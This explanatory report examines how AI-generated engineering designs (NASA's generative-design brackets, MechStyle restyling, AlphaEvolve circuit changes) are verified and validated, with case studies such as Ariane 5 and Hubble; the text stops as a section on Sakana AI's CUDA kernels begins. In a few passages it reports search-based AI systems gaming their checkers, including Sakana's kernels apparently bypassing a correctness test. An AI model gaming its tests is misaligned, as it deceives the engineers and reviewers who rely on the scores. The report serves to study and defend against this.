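# Can AI-generated engineering designs be used safely? Verification, validation and the quality of design review

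## How engineers decide that a design is acceptable

Software now proposes shapes for structural parts, circuit layouts, building plans, control code, hazard analyses and written arguments that a plant is safe. Optimisation programs shaped parts from stated loads long before the current interest in AI. Large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can draft documents, code or analyses in response to a prompt, entered engineering work only in the last few years. The output of both goes through a process that engineers developed for human designers. In that process, a design becomes acceptable by passing a series of checks, each of which can catch some mistakes but not others.

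### From requirements to sign-off

Suppose engineers are designing a metal bracket to hold a coolant pump under the floor of an electric delivery van. They start with requirements, which are written statements of what the part must do. This bracket must carry a 6 kg pump, withstand the vibration of 300,000 km of road, and fit four existing bolt holes. Writing the requirements down reveals disagreements between the people who want the part and the people who will make it. But if nobody thinks of a need, it will be missing from the requirements and from every later step.

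Engineers next carry out a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the system could cause harm. For example, if the bracket cracks, the pump sags, a hose tears off and the battery overheats. According to the National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), engineers then usually estimate how likely and how severe each hazard is, choose a safeguard, and write it up as a testable safety requirement. For the bracket, the safeguard might be a strap that holds the pump in place after a crack.

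Engineers commonly use three methods of hazard analysis. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they go through a design part by part, list the ways each part can fail and trace the effect on the whole. FMEA works well for single failures but less well for harm that arises when every part works as designed. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through a process section by section, often in a chemical plant, and applies guide words such as "no", "more" or "reverse" to each flow, pressure and temperature. The team then works out what could cause each deviation, what would follow, and whether the existing safeguards are enough. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), analysts treat accidents as failures of control. They first map the people and devices that control the system, the commands they give and the feedback they receive. For each command, they then look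 for the conditions under which giving it, withholding it or mistiming it would be dangerous.

After the requirements are settled, a designer chooses the material, thickness and shape. The usual tool is finite element analysis (FEA), which computes stress and deflection by dividing a structure into many small elements. This step exposes conflicts between requirements, such as a weight limit that leaves too little metal around a bolt hole. FEA does not detect errors in the loads that the engineer enters.

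Verification checks that a design meets its written requirements. NASA's *Distinctions between Product Verification and Product Validation* ties verification to each "shall" statement in the specification. Engineers can prove that the design meets these statements by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration. For a van's pump bracket, they might measure the holes, weigh the part and shake it on a test rig. Where software does part of this work, a safety standard may also require tool qualification, which means showing that the tool can be trusted for that use. Validation checks that the requirements and the design serve the real need in real conditions. Engineers might fit the bracket to a van, drive the van through a winter and ask a mechanic to replace the pump. If the mechanic cannot reach the lower bolts, the bracket fails validation even if it meets every written requirement. NASA's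 *Product Validation* recommends involving the people who will operate the product and starting validation early, while changes are cheap.

Design reviews punctuate all of this. A design review is a formal examination by qualified people before the design moves to the next stage, and large projects hold several:

- A requirements review, before design begins, can catch missing or contradictory requirements.
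- A preliminary design review looks at the chosen concept before anyone works out the details, and can catch an unsuitable approach. NASA has projects fix their verification and validation plan once they have dealt with the comments from this review.
- A critical design review examines the finished drawings, code and analyses before manufacture, and can catch errors of detail and requirements that no test covers.
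- An acceptance review compares the test results with the plan before the product goes into use, and can catch tests that somebody skipped or explained away.

Finally, a named person signs off on the design. For buildings and public works, this is often a licensed engineer in responsible charge, who must have personally directed the work. Having to sign gives that person a strong reason to refuse a faulty design, but signing does not itself reveal faults.

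### Passing verification and failing validation

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, the unit that measures the rocket's attitude and movement. Engineers had reused the unit from Ariane 4 almost unchanged, including an alignment function that ran for about 40 seconds after lift-off and served no purpose on the new rocket. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4. A variable related to that velocity became too large for the software to convert, and the unit shut down its processor, as specified.

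The unit passed verification against its specification. The supplier tested it rigorously, in some respects beyond what Ariane 5 was expected to need. But the project partners had jointly agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the requirements, so no test exposed the unit to it. Simulations of the complete flight could also have revealed the problem, but in 1992 engineers dropped their plan to include the real unit and decided to use software that imitated its output. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software against the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure, which a realistic validation would have revealed before the flight.

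The reviewers did not notice that the tests could not expose the limits of the software. For this reason the Inquiry Board lists the review process as a contributory factor, although it calls reviews the overriding means of preventing failures and credits them with handling thousands of problems in a programme of this size. It recommended bringing in outside reviewers to examine the substance of the arguments, rather than only confirm that the verifications had taken place. A long file of passed checks can satisfy a review that only confirms verification, and software can now produce such files quickly.

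Validation also covers only the intended use of a system. The American Patriot air defence system was meant to move often and run for a few hours at each site. According to GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), an investigation by the audit office of the US Congress, one battery in Saudi Arabia had run for over 100 hours when a Scud missile approached in February 1991. By then, a small error in converting the system's clock time had grown to about a third of a second, which shifted the radar's search area by 687 metres. The battery never engaged the missile, and 28 soldiers died. Israeli data had shown the drift two weeks earlier, but Army officials assumed that other users did not run the system for so long.

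### Two kinds of AI proposal

A search-based proposal is a design found by generating many candidates, scoring each with a program and keeping the best. The defining part of this method is the checker, which is the program, test or simulation that decides whether a proposal passes. Generative design, in which software produces the shape of a part from stated loads, fixed surfaces, materials and manufacturing limits, works in a similar way, with a structural calculation steering the shape. The score that reaches the engineer is real evidence, but only about what the checker measures. The search also tends to weaken the design in ways the checker doesn't measure. If the pump bracket's checker includes braking loads but omits the push of a mechanic's wrench, the program will remove the metal that only the wrench needs, because every gram saved improves the score.

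A language model's proposal arrives as text, a drawing or code that looks like the work of a competent professional, usually without a score. The model has learned what hazard tables and design reports look like, so it can produce a table with the right columns, vocabulary and tone in which one row is wrong and another is missing. Poor human work is often clumsily presented, but a language model's errors mostly lack that warning sign, so an engineer has to check the content from the first line. The two kinds of proposal can also be combined, as when a language model writes thousands of candidate programs and a checker scores them. Those results belong with the search-based proposals, because the checker is again what matters.

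Neither search programs nor language models leave the record that a reviewer would want. A search program can log its candidates and their scores, but it can't log the reason a rib curves to the left, because nobody decided that it should. The rejected candidates often disappear, as do the engineer's adjustments to the scoring between runs, which may be the most consequential choices in the process. A language model fills in assumptions where the prompt leaves out details, often without marking them, and leaves no record of the alternatives it might have produced. It will supply reasons on request, but these are also generated text, and a reviewer has to check them like the rest.

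Human teams also lose track of the reasons for their design decisions, as happened in the Ariane case. Engineers had found seven variables in the alignment software whose conversion could fail. They protected four and left three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%. The Inquiry Board was able to learn afterwards that the engineers had thought the three values were physically limited or had a large margin. But it found no justification for the decision in the source code, and concluded that the volume of documents had hidden the assumption from any outside reviewer. With an AI proposal, there may be no such reasoning to recover. NASA already treats recording decisions, rationale and assumptions as a duty within validation, and says this work is often underemphasised. For an AI proposal, somebody has to write the rationale from scratch, which in practice means working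 out why the design should be acceptable.

### Why independent checks matter

An independent check is made by a person or method that does not share the designer's assumptions, data or tools. The Hubble Space Telescope went into orbit in 1990 with a main mirror of the wrong shape because the contractor, Perkin-Elmer, relied on a check that was not independent. According to NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990), Perkin-Elmer polished the mirror in repeated cycles, each time measuring the surface with an optical device and removing glass where the device showed an error. One lens in that device was 1.3 mm out of place. Perkin-Elmer verified the finished mirror with the same device, so the mirror measured as excellent even though its error was ten times the permitted tolerance.

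Search-based design works much like this. A search revises the proposal over many cycles until a checker gives it a good score, and the same checker then supplies the evidence that the design is good. Any fault in the checker is carried into the design and doesn't show up in the test results. At Perkin-Elmer, two other instruments showed the error, but the staff dismissed both as faulty. The formal reviews also missed it. Rodney notes in *Hubble Space Telescope SRM&QA Observations and Lessons Learned* that they covered the optical assembly as a whole but not its elements, and that nobody filed the discrepant readings as formal reports, which would have forced a more visible assessment.

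Simple arithmetic shows what independence is worth. Suppose each of two checks catches 80% of faults and so misses 20%. If the checks are independent, the second one misses a fifth of the faults that got past the first, and together they miss 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%. If they share the same blind spots, the second check catches nothing new and together they miss 20%. Out of 1,000 faults, 40 get through in one case and 200 in the other, though the project has paid for two checks either way. (Checks chosen to cover each other's weak points can do better than 4%.)

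Most real pairs lie somewhere between. Analysts of human error in nuclear plants have a formula for partial dependence, from a handbook method known as THERP, and Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, write it in a general form. If *k* is the chance that the second task fails on its own and *a* is the degree of dependence, from 0 to 1, then the chance that it fails once the first has failed is *a* + (1 − *a*)*k*. Multiplying by the first check's miss rate of 20%, with *k* also at 20%, gives these joint results:

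| Dependence between the two checks | *a* | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4% |
| Low | 0.05 | 4.8% |
| Moderate | 0.143 | 6.3% |
| High | 0.5 | 12% |
| Complete | 1 | 20% |

The formula describes plant operators performing one action after another, so it serves only as an illustration for design checks. Yang and Park point out that the standard values of *a* lack a documented basis even for plant operators. They estimated *a* from students running a simulated reactor and got values from about 0.2 to 1 across eight pairs of actions, but each estimate is based on only one or two joint failures.

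Software provides better evidence that people working separately can share blind spots. In 1978 researchers proposed N-version programming, which means writing several versions of a critical program and letting them vote, on the assumption that versions written separately will fail independently. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, had 27 students at two universities write the same missile-warning program from one specification, forbade them to discuss it, and ran a million tests on the results. Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of tests. But several programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and in some tests as many as eight failed at once. The programmers also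 gave surprisingly similar answers about which parts of the problem were hardest. The experiment used students and a single problem, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other work. But it shows that we can't assume failures will be independent just because people worked separately.

The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes that language models have revived the question of whether N-version programming improves reliability, because they make extra versions easy to produce. Ten drafts from one model all come from the same training, so there is less reason to treat them as independent than there was for the programs written by Knight and Leveson's students. The same doubt applies when a model reviews its own output. Duplicating hardware doesn't protect against a design error either. Ariane 5's backup inertial unit ran the same software as the active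 unit and failed for the same reason, about 0.05 seconds earlier.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output and overlook what it leaves out, makes a human reviewer a less independent check on a machine's proposal. Suppose a language model drafts the FMEA for the pump bracket, rates a cracked weld as minor and omits corrosion. The reviewer may accept the wrong rating, or may correct it but still not think of corrosion. The second error is harder to notice because nothing in the draft mentions corrosion. In both cases the reviewer begins to miss the same problems as the model, and the chance that both miss a problem rises from 4% towards 20% in the table above.

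Safe use of an AI-generated design therefore depends on whether the checks are sufficient for that design and whether AI assistance makes reviewers worse at checking. Engineers can largely answer the first question by examining the checker and the test records to find out what the checker measures, what it omits, and whether there is an independent check as well. Answering the second requires studies of reviewers working with and without the AI's draft.

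## Generative design of spacecraft parts at NASA

Metal brackets are a good first case for examining whether the usual checks are enough for an AI-generated design, because engineers understand the physics, they can measure the finished part, and anyone with the same inputs can recalculate the software's score. At NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center in Maryland, the research engineer Ryan McClelland uses commercial generative design software to shape brackets, mounts and optical benches for scientific instruments. He calls the results Evolved Structures. In *Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing* (2022), McClelland described a process that combines generative design with machine tools and 3D printers that work directly from the resulting computer model.

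NASA had flown hardware designed by a search program well before this. For Space Technology 5, a mission of three small satellites launched in March 2006, engineers at NASA's Ames Research Center wrote an evolutionary algorithm to design an antenna. The algorithm bent a virtual wire at random, simulated the resulting antenna, kept the best candidates and varied them again. The chosen design looked like a badly bent paper clip. Mission planners then changed the satellites' orbit, and the antenna no longer met the requirements. The engineers revised the scoring, ran the search again and had new prototypes within about a month. The first antenna suited only the conditions in its scoring program, and the metal parts that Goddard's software shapes have the same limitation.

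### How topology optimisation removes material

The method behind this kind of software is topology optimisation, which works out where in a given space to put material. Ha, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Guided Human-In-the-Loop Inverse Design of High Performance Engineering Structures*, set out its most basic form. The engineer specifies the space, the points where the part is fixed, the loads and the amount of material. The program divides the space into small elements and gives each one a density *x* between 0 (empty) and 1 (solid). It then searches for the densities that minimise the compliance *c*, a measure of how far the part gives way under load:

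minimise *c* = *U*ᵀ*KU*

subject to *KU* = *F*, *V*/*V*₀ = *f* and 0 ≤ *x* ≤ 1

Here *F* represents the applied forces, *U* the movements they cause and *K* the stiffness of the whole part. The first constraint keeps the part in equilibrium with its loads. The second fixes the share of the space that the material may fill, for example 20%. The program makes an element's stiffness proportional to *x*³, so an element at half density uses half the material of a solid one but provides only an eighth of the stiffness. Because partial densities provide little stiffness for the material they use, the program tends to make each element either solid or empty.

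Compliance is the sum of every element's contribution. Adding a little material to one element reduces the total by an amount proportional to 3*x*² times the energy with which the loads deform that element. If the loads hardly deform an element, extra material there adds almost no stiffness. The total amount of material is fixed, so the program moves material from these elements to ones that deform more. After enough rounds, only struts running between the loads and the supports remain.

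In these equations, only *F* describes what will happen to the part in service. If *F* leaves out a force, such as the push of the mechanic's wrench on the pump bracket, that force causes no deformation in the model, so the metal needed to resist it counts as surplus.

### From requirements to a finished part

McClelland's *Evolved Structures Guide for GSFC Applications* gives the procedure for Goddard's engineers. They first list every known requirement and its source, including bolt patterns, clearances, loads, permitted movement, temperatures and possible materials. They then translate these requirements into shapes and forces that the software can use.

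Engineers define the geometry with two kinds of solid. A "preserve" is metal that must be present in the finished part, such as the pad around a bolt hole. An "obstacle" is a region that must stay empty. For each bolt, the guide recommends a pad three bolt diameters across and one diameter thick, with an obstacle above it that leaves room for the washer, the cutting tool and some error in the hole's position. Obstacles also reserve space for light paths, neighbouring components and the route a technician will use to install an instrument. If the engineer forgets to block off a region, the software may fill it with metal.

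The most common loads come from launch. The engineer represents each component that the part will carry as a point mass at its centre of gravity and applies an acceleration to it. In the guide's example, a part supports components of 5 kg and 10 kg. Adding 20% for the part itself gives 18 kg, and Goddard's standard curve gives an acceleration of about 32 times gravity for that mass, so the part must withstand a force equal to the weight of nearly 580 kg. The engineer applies this load along the x, y and z axes as separate load cases, and the software must produce a design that withstands all three. Forces that occur at other times, such as a kick from an astronaut, need their own load cases.

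The engineer then generates the shape, usually by asking for the greatest stiffness at a given mass, with a safety factor of 2 to 3. The mass target starts at about 20% of the mass that the part supports. If stresses stay low and vibration frequencies stay high, the engineer lowers the target, sometimes to 5%. The engineer chooses the final target partly by looking at the result. McClelland says on NASA Goddard's web page *Generative Design* that "the algorithms do need a human eye" because they sometimes make structures too thin.

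The software's own stress calculation uses coarse cubes and misses local peaks near the bolts. The guide therefore requires a separate, detailed FEA before anyone makes the part, and after any manual edits to its shape. For each load case, the engineer calculates a margin of safety:

margin = strength ÷ (safety factor × computed stress) − 1

The safety factor is generally 1.25 against yield, the point at which the metal bends permanently, and 1.4 against breaking. A part passes with any positive margin. A second analysis finds the part's natural vibration frequencies. For small components such as electronics boxes, the lowest must be above 100 Hz to avoid the low-frequency shaking of the launch. Specialists then examine flight parts more extensively, including their response to vibration.

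Some of these results depend on how the engineer reads them. FEA often shows unrealistically high stress around a bolt hole, because the model holds the hole perfectly rigid, and the guide generally accepts the stress one element further away. In the guide's example, this lowers the stress from 232.5 to 83 MPa. For an aluminium alloy that yields at 276 MPa, the higher stress would give a failing margin of −0.05 and the lower one a passing margin of +1.66. The practice is reasonable, but a reviewer who sees only the table of margins can't tell which stress the engineer used.

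The separate FEA is also only partly independent. It can reveal errors that come from the coarse cubes. But in the software that the guide recommends, the loads, fixed points and materials transfer automatically from the design study, so a mistake in any of them transfers too. (Structural software can also have errors of its own.)

The finished model then goes to a milling machine or a 3D printer. McClelland recommends milling for most parts, because milled parts in Goddard's usual materials are the easiest and cheapest to qualify for flight. Inspectors measure the bolted surfaces as they would on any other part. They also check at least the position and size of each curved member, mainly to catch gross errors, such as a part made from the wrong file. A full 3D scan is optional. A vibration test can then show whether the real part has the frequencies the analysis predicted.

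### A load that nobody stated

Suppose an engineer needs an aluminium arm that sticks out 100 mm from a wall and carries 500 N at its tip, roughly the weight of a 50 kg object. The greatest bending stress is 6*FL*/(*bh*²), where *F* is the force, *L* the length, *b* the width and *h* the height of the arm. One candidate design is 20 mm wide and 10 mm high, and the other is 5 mm wide and 20 mm high.

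Because the formula squares the height, the tall, thin arm reaches the same stress with half the metal. It is also twice as stiff under the stated load, so an optimiser would choose it every time. Then someone ships the assembly on its side, or a technician braces against the arm while reaching for something else, and the 500 N acts sideways. Width and height change places in the formula:

| | 20 mm wide, 10 mm high | 5 mm wide, 20 mm high |
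|---|---|---|
| Cross-section | 200 mm² | 100 mm² |
| Stress under 500 N downwards | 150 MPa | 150 MPa |
| Margin against yield | +0.47 | +0.47 |
| Stress under 500 N sideways | 75 MPa | 600 MPa |
| Margin against yield | +1.94 | −0.63 |

The margins use NASA's safety factor of 1.25 and a yield strength of 276 MPa, typical of the alloy 6061-T6. A sideways load of only 230 N would start to bend the thin arm permanently. The arm passes verification with strength to spare but fails validation because the requirements left out a real load.

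A finer mesh or a different FEA program would still give 150 MPa, because the mistake is in the list of loads. It would be more useful for a second person to list the loads, based on how people will make, carry, install and use the part, before seeing the first list. Once the sideways load is included, the design problem is easy to solve with a square arm 11.1 mm on each side, which carries either load at 219 MPa, just within the limit, and needs only 23% more metal than the thin arm. The square arm saves 38% of the wide arm's weight instead of 50%, because part of the original saving came from leaving out a load.

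Goddard's practice of applying the launch load along all three axes would have caught this omission, but it does not cover loads that occur outside launch. McClelland's guide includes a real example, in which engineers had two versions of a part, one with its four bolt pads joined and one with them separate. The version with separate pads was stiffer for its mass, but its pads deflected during machining under the push of the milling cutter, which the launch load cases do not include. Joining the pads can make such a part easier to machine and gives the load an alternative path, but it adds some mass.

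### What stress analysis can miss

Even with a complete list of loads, a part can fail in ways that a stress calculation does not show. For example, a slender strut under compression can buckle, which means it bows sideways and collapses. If an aluminium rod 3 mm thick and 200 mm long is free to pivot at both ends, the metal yields at about 1,950 N, but by Euler's formula the rod buckles at 68 N. The stress at that load is below 10 MPa, so the rod looks almost unused on a stress plot, and an optimiser set to reduce weight would make it thinner still.

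Topology optimisation often produces long, thin struts. McClelland writes that the software's buckling constraints are "not yet well explored" for Goddard's work, although the parts generally meet their buckling requirements easily in the later FEA. His guide explains how to run the stress and vibration analyses but gives no procedure for buckling.

Designers who distrust a thin member often thicken it by hand afterwards, which can undo some of what the optimisation achieved. Ha and colleagues at MIT built HiTopAI, a system that lets the designer intervene earlier. It interrupts the optimisation after 50 rounds, when a rough layout has appeared, and a machine-learning model highlights the region the designer is most likely to want to change. The designer can move, reshape or reject the region, and then sets a larger minimum thickness inside it. The optimisation runs again with that requirement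 and may thicken the member, merge it with its neighbours or remove it.

In the main demonstration, the program optimised an L-shaped bracket for stiffness, and a separate analysis showed that its longest compression member would buckle first. HiTopAI highlighted that member. The designer spent 15 seconds adjusting the outline and tripled the minimum thickness, and the new shape buckled at a load 39% higher. The whole process took 344 seconds, compared with 329 for a conventional run. In another example, the designer enlarged a joint where six members met. The revised joint had five members, and the smallest angle between them grew from 20.4° to 40.9°, which makes the joint easier to manufacture.

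The 39% comes from a single bracket, and the baseline appears to be the rough layout after 50 rounds. A finished conventional design would have been a fairer comparison. Ha and colleagues trained the machine-learning model on computer-generated examples in which a simulated designer always picks the longest member, or always the most complex joint, and they leave studies with real designers to future work. The model does not calculate buckling. In this bracket the longest member happened to be the one that buckled, and the designer still had to recognise that as a problem. To fix such problems, designers can so far only make a region thicker or thinner, according to Winn in *New AI 'copilot' lets engineers guide structural designs as algorithms create them*.

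A single stress calculation also does not reveal fatigue, in which repeated loading can start a crack at a stress that the part would easily survive once. Handbooks commonly list the fatigue strength of 6061-T6 aluminium as about 97 MPa over 500 million cycles, so both arms in the table, at 150 MPa, would eventually crack if the load kept reversing. Fatigue matters less for a bracket that has to survive a launch, since two minutes of vibration at 100 Hz is only 12,000 cycles, but a pump bracket on a delivery van goes through far more. The steps in Goddard's guide do not include a fatigue calculation, so anyone using them for a vehicle would have to add one.

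Engineers using FEA also normally assume that the metal is sound and uniform. 3D printing can leave pores or poorly fused layers inside a part, where an ordinary inspection will not find them. The guide warns that printed parts may need CT scans or eddy-current inspection, which detects flaws by how they disturb an electric current in the metal. Preliminary strength figures can come from the company that prints the part, but final values for flight parts must come from tests.

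### Adding stress analysis to a generative AI tool

Goddard's software calculates stress from the first round. Many tools that reshape 3D models from a text prompt do not, and Faruqi, Nisser and colleagues (2025) measured the consequences in *MechStyle*. They took 30 popular, structurally sound models from Thingiverse, a website where people share designs for 3D printing. A generative AI program then restyled each model in six ways, including "brick", "cactus" and "crochet". For each of the 180 results, the team simulated a drop onto a hard floor and checked whether the highest stress stayed below the yield strength of the plastic. Only 46, or 26%, passed. A pen holder in the brick style reached four times the yield stress, while a phone stand in the same style passed.

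MechStyle runs FEA during restyling and reduces or stops further changes wherever the stress gets too high. One simulation takes 4.6 minutes on average and restyling takes 200 steps, so simulating every step would take more than 15 hours. MechStyle's developers therefore tested four simulation schedules, two of which run a simulation when the shape has changed noticeably relative to its local thickness. They combined each schedule with each of three ways of limiting the changes. Across the 12 combinations, the share of restyled models that passed ranged from 80.2% to 100%, and three combinations reached 100%.

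This is a large improvement, and it did not measurably weaken the styling. But MechStyle used the same simulated drop to guide the changes and to test the results, much as the makers of Hubble's mirror used one optical device both to guide the polishing and to check it. The 100% is therefore good evidence that MechStyle's designs pass its simulated test, but weaker evidence that the printed objects last. Other search programs have learned to exploit the tests used to check them. Faruqi and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the original model is sound, the simulated stress closely matches real stress, and the drop adequately represents normal use. They also note that the printing method and settings can cause failures that the simulation does not cover.

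The last of those assumptions is the weakest. MIT News' *Generative AI tool helps 3D print personal items that sustain daily use* gives the example of a cactus-shaped wall hook for mugs, coats and backpacks. A hook has to hold weight for months, and plastic slowly deforms under a steady load, but the drop test does not apply a steady load. An engineer at Goddard would enter the hanging weight as a load case. Faruqi and colleagues chose a general drop test because they designed MechStyle for non-experts, who may not know which loads to enter.

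### NASA's claimed gains and the flight record

McClelland reports in *Evolved Structures* that Evolved Structures reduce development time and cost by a factor of more than 10 and improve structural performance by a factor of more than 3. He compares designs for a bracket on EXCITE, a balloon-borne telescope for studying the atmospheres of planets around other stars. Two experts, a designer and an analyst, developed their versions over two days. The software produced two designs in about an hour, and McClelland reports that both were stiffer, stronger and easier to manufacture than the experts' versions. On NASA's Goddard page, he adds that the parts save up to two-thirds of the weight and that their stresses are almost ten times lower than in parts designed by an expert.

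All of these figures come from NASA, mostly from the engineer who developed the process. The detailed comparison covers one bracket, and the hour of design time excludes the specialist analysis, inspection and testing that a flight part needs. The claim about low stress is still relevant to safety. Most of Goddard's structures are designed for stiffness more than for strength, so they usually work far below the stress they could bear. This gives them some reserve against a load nobody specified, unlike a part trimmed to the limit of its strength.

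*Generative Design and Digital Manufacturing* (McClelland, 2023), a set of slides, describes the process as demonstrated by test and already in use on NASA missions. Planned uses included Dragonfly, a rotorcraft for Saturn's moon Titan, and Mars Sample Return. The part most likely to have flown is an aluminium scaffold for the back of the EXCITE telescope. NASA had hoped for a test flight in autumn 2023, and the telescope flew by balloon from Fort Sumner, New Mexico, on 31 August 2024, according to NASA's *EXCITE 2024* (2024). The scaffold was probably on board, but the flight announcement does not list the telescope's parts. A balloon flight also does not reproduce the vibration of a rocket launch, which most of these parts have to survive.

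There is little more recent evidence. The Goddard page lists its last update as February 2026 but repeats the same gains and still describes the EXCITE flight as a plan for 2023. Holmes reports in *Text-to-spaceship* that Goddard's engineers are also working on text-to-structure workflows that would start from a written description of the part. If software produces the load cases from that description, an engineer will have to check them before the shape is generated, because the optimisation and the FEA that follows will both use them without testing them.

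## Circuits and GPU programs found by automated search

A stress calculation or vibration test covers only the loads an engineer thought to apply. Digital circuits can be checked more thoroughly. A simple arithmetic circuit has a finite number of possible inputs, so software can sometimes prove that a new version gives the right answer for all of them. Two cases from 2025 show how much depends on the quality of the check. Google DeepMind's search system AlphaEvolve proposed a change to an arithmetic circuit in a Google AI chip, and the change had to pass functional verification before Google would use it. Sakana AI, a Japanese company, reported that its "AI CUDA Engineer" had made common AI operations 10 to 100 times faster, but an outsider then found that some of its programs had bypassed the test for correct answers.

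### The generate, score and select loop

Both systems use language models to write candidate programs and a checker to choose among them. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe how this works at DeepMind. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the blocks of code that the system may change, and writes an evaluation function that gives any candidate one or more scores. The system then repeats four steps:

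1. It picks a parent program from a database of earlier candidates, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs into a prompt, usually with their scores, and asks for an improvement.
3. A language model writes an edit to the parent program.
4. The evaluation function runs and scores the edited program, and promising candidates go into the database.

The database holds other programs besides the current best one. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the selection also preserves variety, for example in program length and complexity. A run may need thousands of candidates, and evaluating one can take 100 hours of computing, so AlphaEvolve can start with small, easy tests and run those that need more computing only on candidates that do well.

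Novikov and colleagues write that automatic evaluation lets AlphaEvolve avoid incorrect suggestions from the language model. This works only for errors that the evaluation function detects. A program with an undetected error can score highly and then appear in later prompts as an example to build on.

### A circuit change in a Google chip

Google's Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) are chips designed for AI work, much of which is matrix multiplication. Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to try to reduce the area and power consumption of an arithmetic circuit in the TPU's matrix multiplication unit without changing the circuit's function. Engineers had written the circuit in Verilog, the standard language for describing hardware, and had already optimised it heavily. AlphaEvolve found a simple rewrite that removed unnecessary bits. TPU designers confirmed that the result was correct, and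 Google integrated it into an upcoming TPU.

Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), stresses that such a proposal must pass "robust verification methods" to confirm that the circuit still works. Neither publication names the methods or says how much area or power the change saved. The process was sound in outline, but an outsider cannot judge how strong the verification was.

Synthesis tools, which translate Verilog into logic gates, independently found the same improvement at a later stage. This makes it more likely that the bits were unnecessary. It also means the finished chip would probably have had the improvement anyway, so AlphaEvolve's contribution was to make the change earlier and in code that engineers could read.

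A year later, Google DeepMind (2026) described AlphaEvolve as a regular tool for designing the next generation of TPUs. Its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, said that one proposed circuit was "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that it went directly into the chip. DeepMind does not make clear whether this is the circuit from 2025. Designers can confirm the removal of a few unused bits by reading the code, but reading gives them less assurance about a counterintuitive circuit, so they have to rely more on formal verification.

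### Proving that two circuits agree

Formal equivalence checking is a proof that two circuits agree on every permitted input. The software feeds the same input to both circuits and compares their outputs. If *f* is the original circuit, *g* is the new one and *P* is the condition that permitted inputs satisfy, the software searches for an input *x* for which

*P*(*x*) is true and *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*)

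If the software finds such an input, the engineer has an exact example of the fault. If it proves that none exists, the circuits are equivalent under *P*.

For a very small circuit, a program can test every input. But two 32-bit inputs have 2⁶⁴ combinations, and testing a billion of them per second would take about 585 years. Equivalence checkers instead analyze the logic and rule out large groups of inputs at once. Multipliers are among the hardest circuits for them, and engineers often have to divide the proof into smaller parts.

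Suppose a circuit multiplies two decimal digits, each stored as a 4-bit number. Four bits can hold any value from 0 to 15, so a general 4-bit multiplier needs eight output bits for products up to 225. In this design, the specification guarantees that neither input exceeds 9. The product is then at most 81, and seven bits can represent any number up to 127, so the eighth bit is always zero. A search program that gets a better score for a smaller circuit will remove it. The equivalence checker compares the original and smaller circuits on all 100 permitted pairs of inputs, finds no difference and correctly reports that they are equivalent.

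Then another team reuses the circuit in a product where the inputs can go up to 15:

| Inputs | Permitted by the specification | Correct product | Output without the eighth bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 9 | Yes | 81 | 81 |
| 9 × 14 | No | 126 | 126 |
| 10 × 13 | No | 130 | 2 |
| 15 × 15 | No | 225 | 97 |

The circuit returns 128 too little whenever the product is 128 or more, which happens for 32 of the 256 possible pairs. The rest give the right answer, so a quick trial with a few larger numbers could easily miss the error. The proof was correct, but it depended on an assumption that no longer holds, much as Ariane 5 exceeded a range of values that had been safe on Ariane 4.

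A reviewer therefore needs to know what *P* requires and what enforces it. Engineers can use a second proof to show that the circuit supplying the digits never sends a number above 9. They can also add a detector for such numbers. A 4-bit number exceeds 9 exactly when its 8s bit is 1 and at least one of its 4s and 2s bits is 1, so the detector needs only two logic gates per input, though these use up some of the area saved.

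*P* can also be so strict that no input satisfies it. If a typing error makes *P* require the first input to be both at most 9 and at least 10, there are no permitted inputs and so no counterexamples. The proof will then succeed for any circuit, including one that always returns zero. Engineers can guard against this by having the software produce at least one permitted input.

Google's change probably carried less of this risk than the decimal multiplier. Synthesis tools normally remove logic only when they can show from the design itself that it is redundant, without relying on assumptions about the inputs from another team's circuit.

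### Hardware code with no original to compare

Equivalence checking needs a trusted original, so engineers can use it to check a smaller version of an existing circuit but not a circuit that a language model has written from an English description. *EvolVE* (2026) applies evolutionary search to both kinds of task, generating Verilog and optimising it.

For new code, the checker is often a testbench, a program that simulates the circuit on chosen inputs and compares its outputs with the expected ones. VeriReason, one of the systems that *EvolVE* cites, uses feedback from testbenches to train its model. Testbenches catch many ordinary mistakes, but they try only a sample of the possible inputs. If the multiplier had to handle every number up to 15, a testbench with 20 random pairs would fail to detect the missing bit about 7% of the time. A fault that only one pair of 32-bit numbers triggers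 would go undetected in almost any amount of random testing.

Formal verification can cover every case here too, if engineers first specify the properties the circuit must have. For example, if several processors share one memory, the circuit that controls access must never admit two at once. Verification software then tries to prove that this holds in every state the circuit can reach. But a circuit that never admits any processor also has this property, and it is smaller than one that works. A search that rewards small circuits will tend to find it unless the engineers also require that every processor eventually gets access.

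A language model can write both the circuit and the properties to be proved about it, but if it misreads the description, the same mistake may appear in each. The proof would then succeed for a circuit that does the wrong thing. It is safer for someone who has not seen the generated code to derive the properties from the requirements.

### Sakana AI's faulty speed-ups

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) presented a system that writes software for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI models. The system takes operations from PyTorch, a widely used AI library, and translates them into kernels, which are programs that each perform one operation on a GPU. It writes the kernels in CUDA, Nvidia's platform for this purpose, and uses evolutionary search to make them faster.

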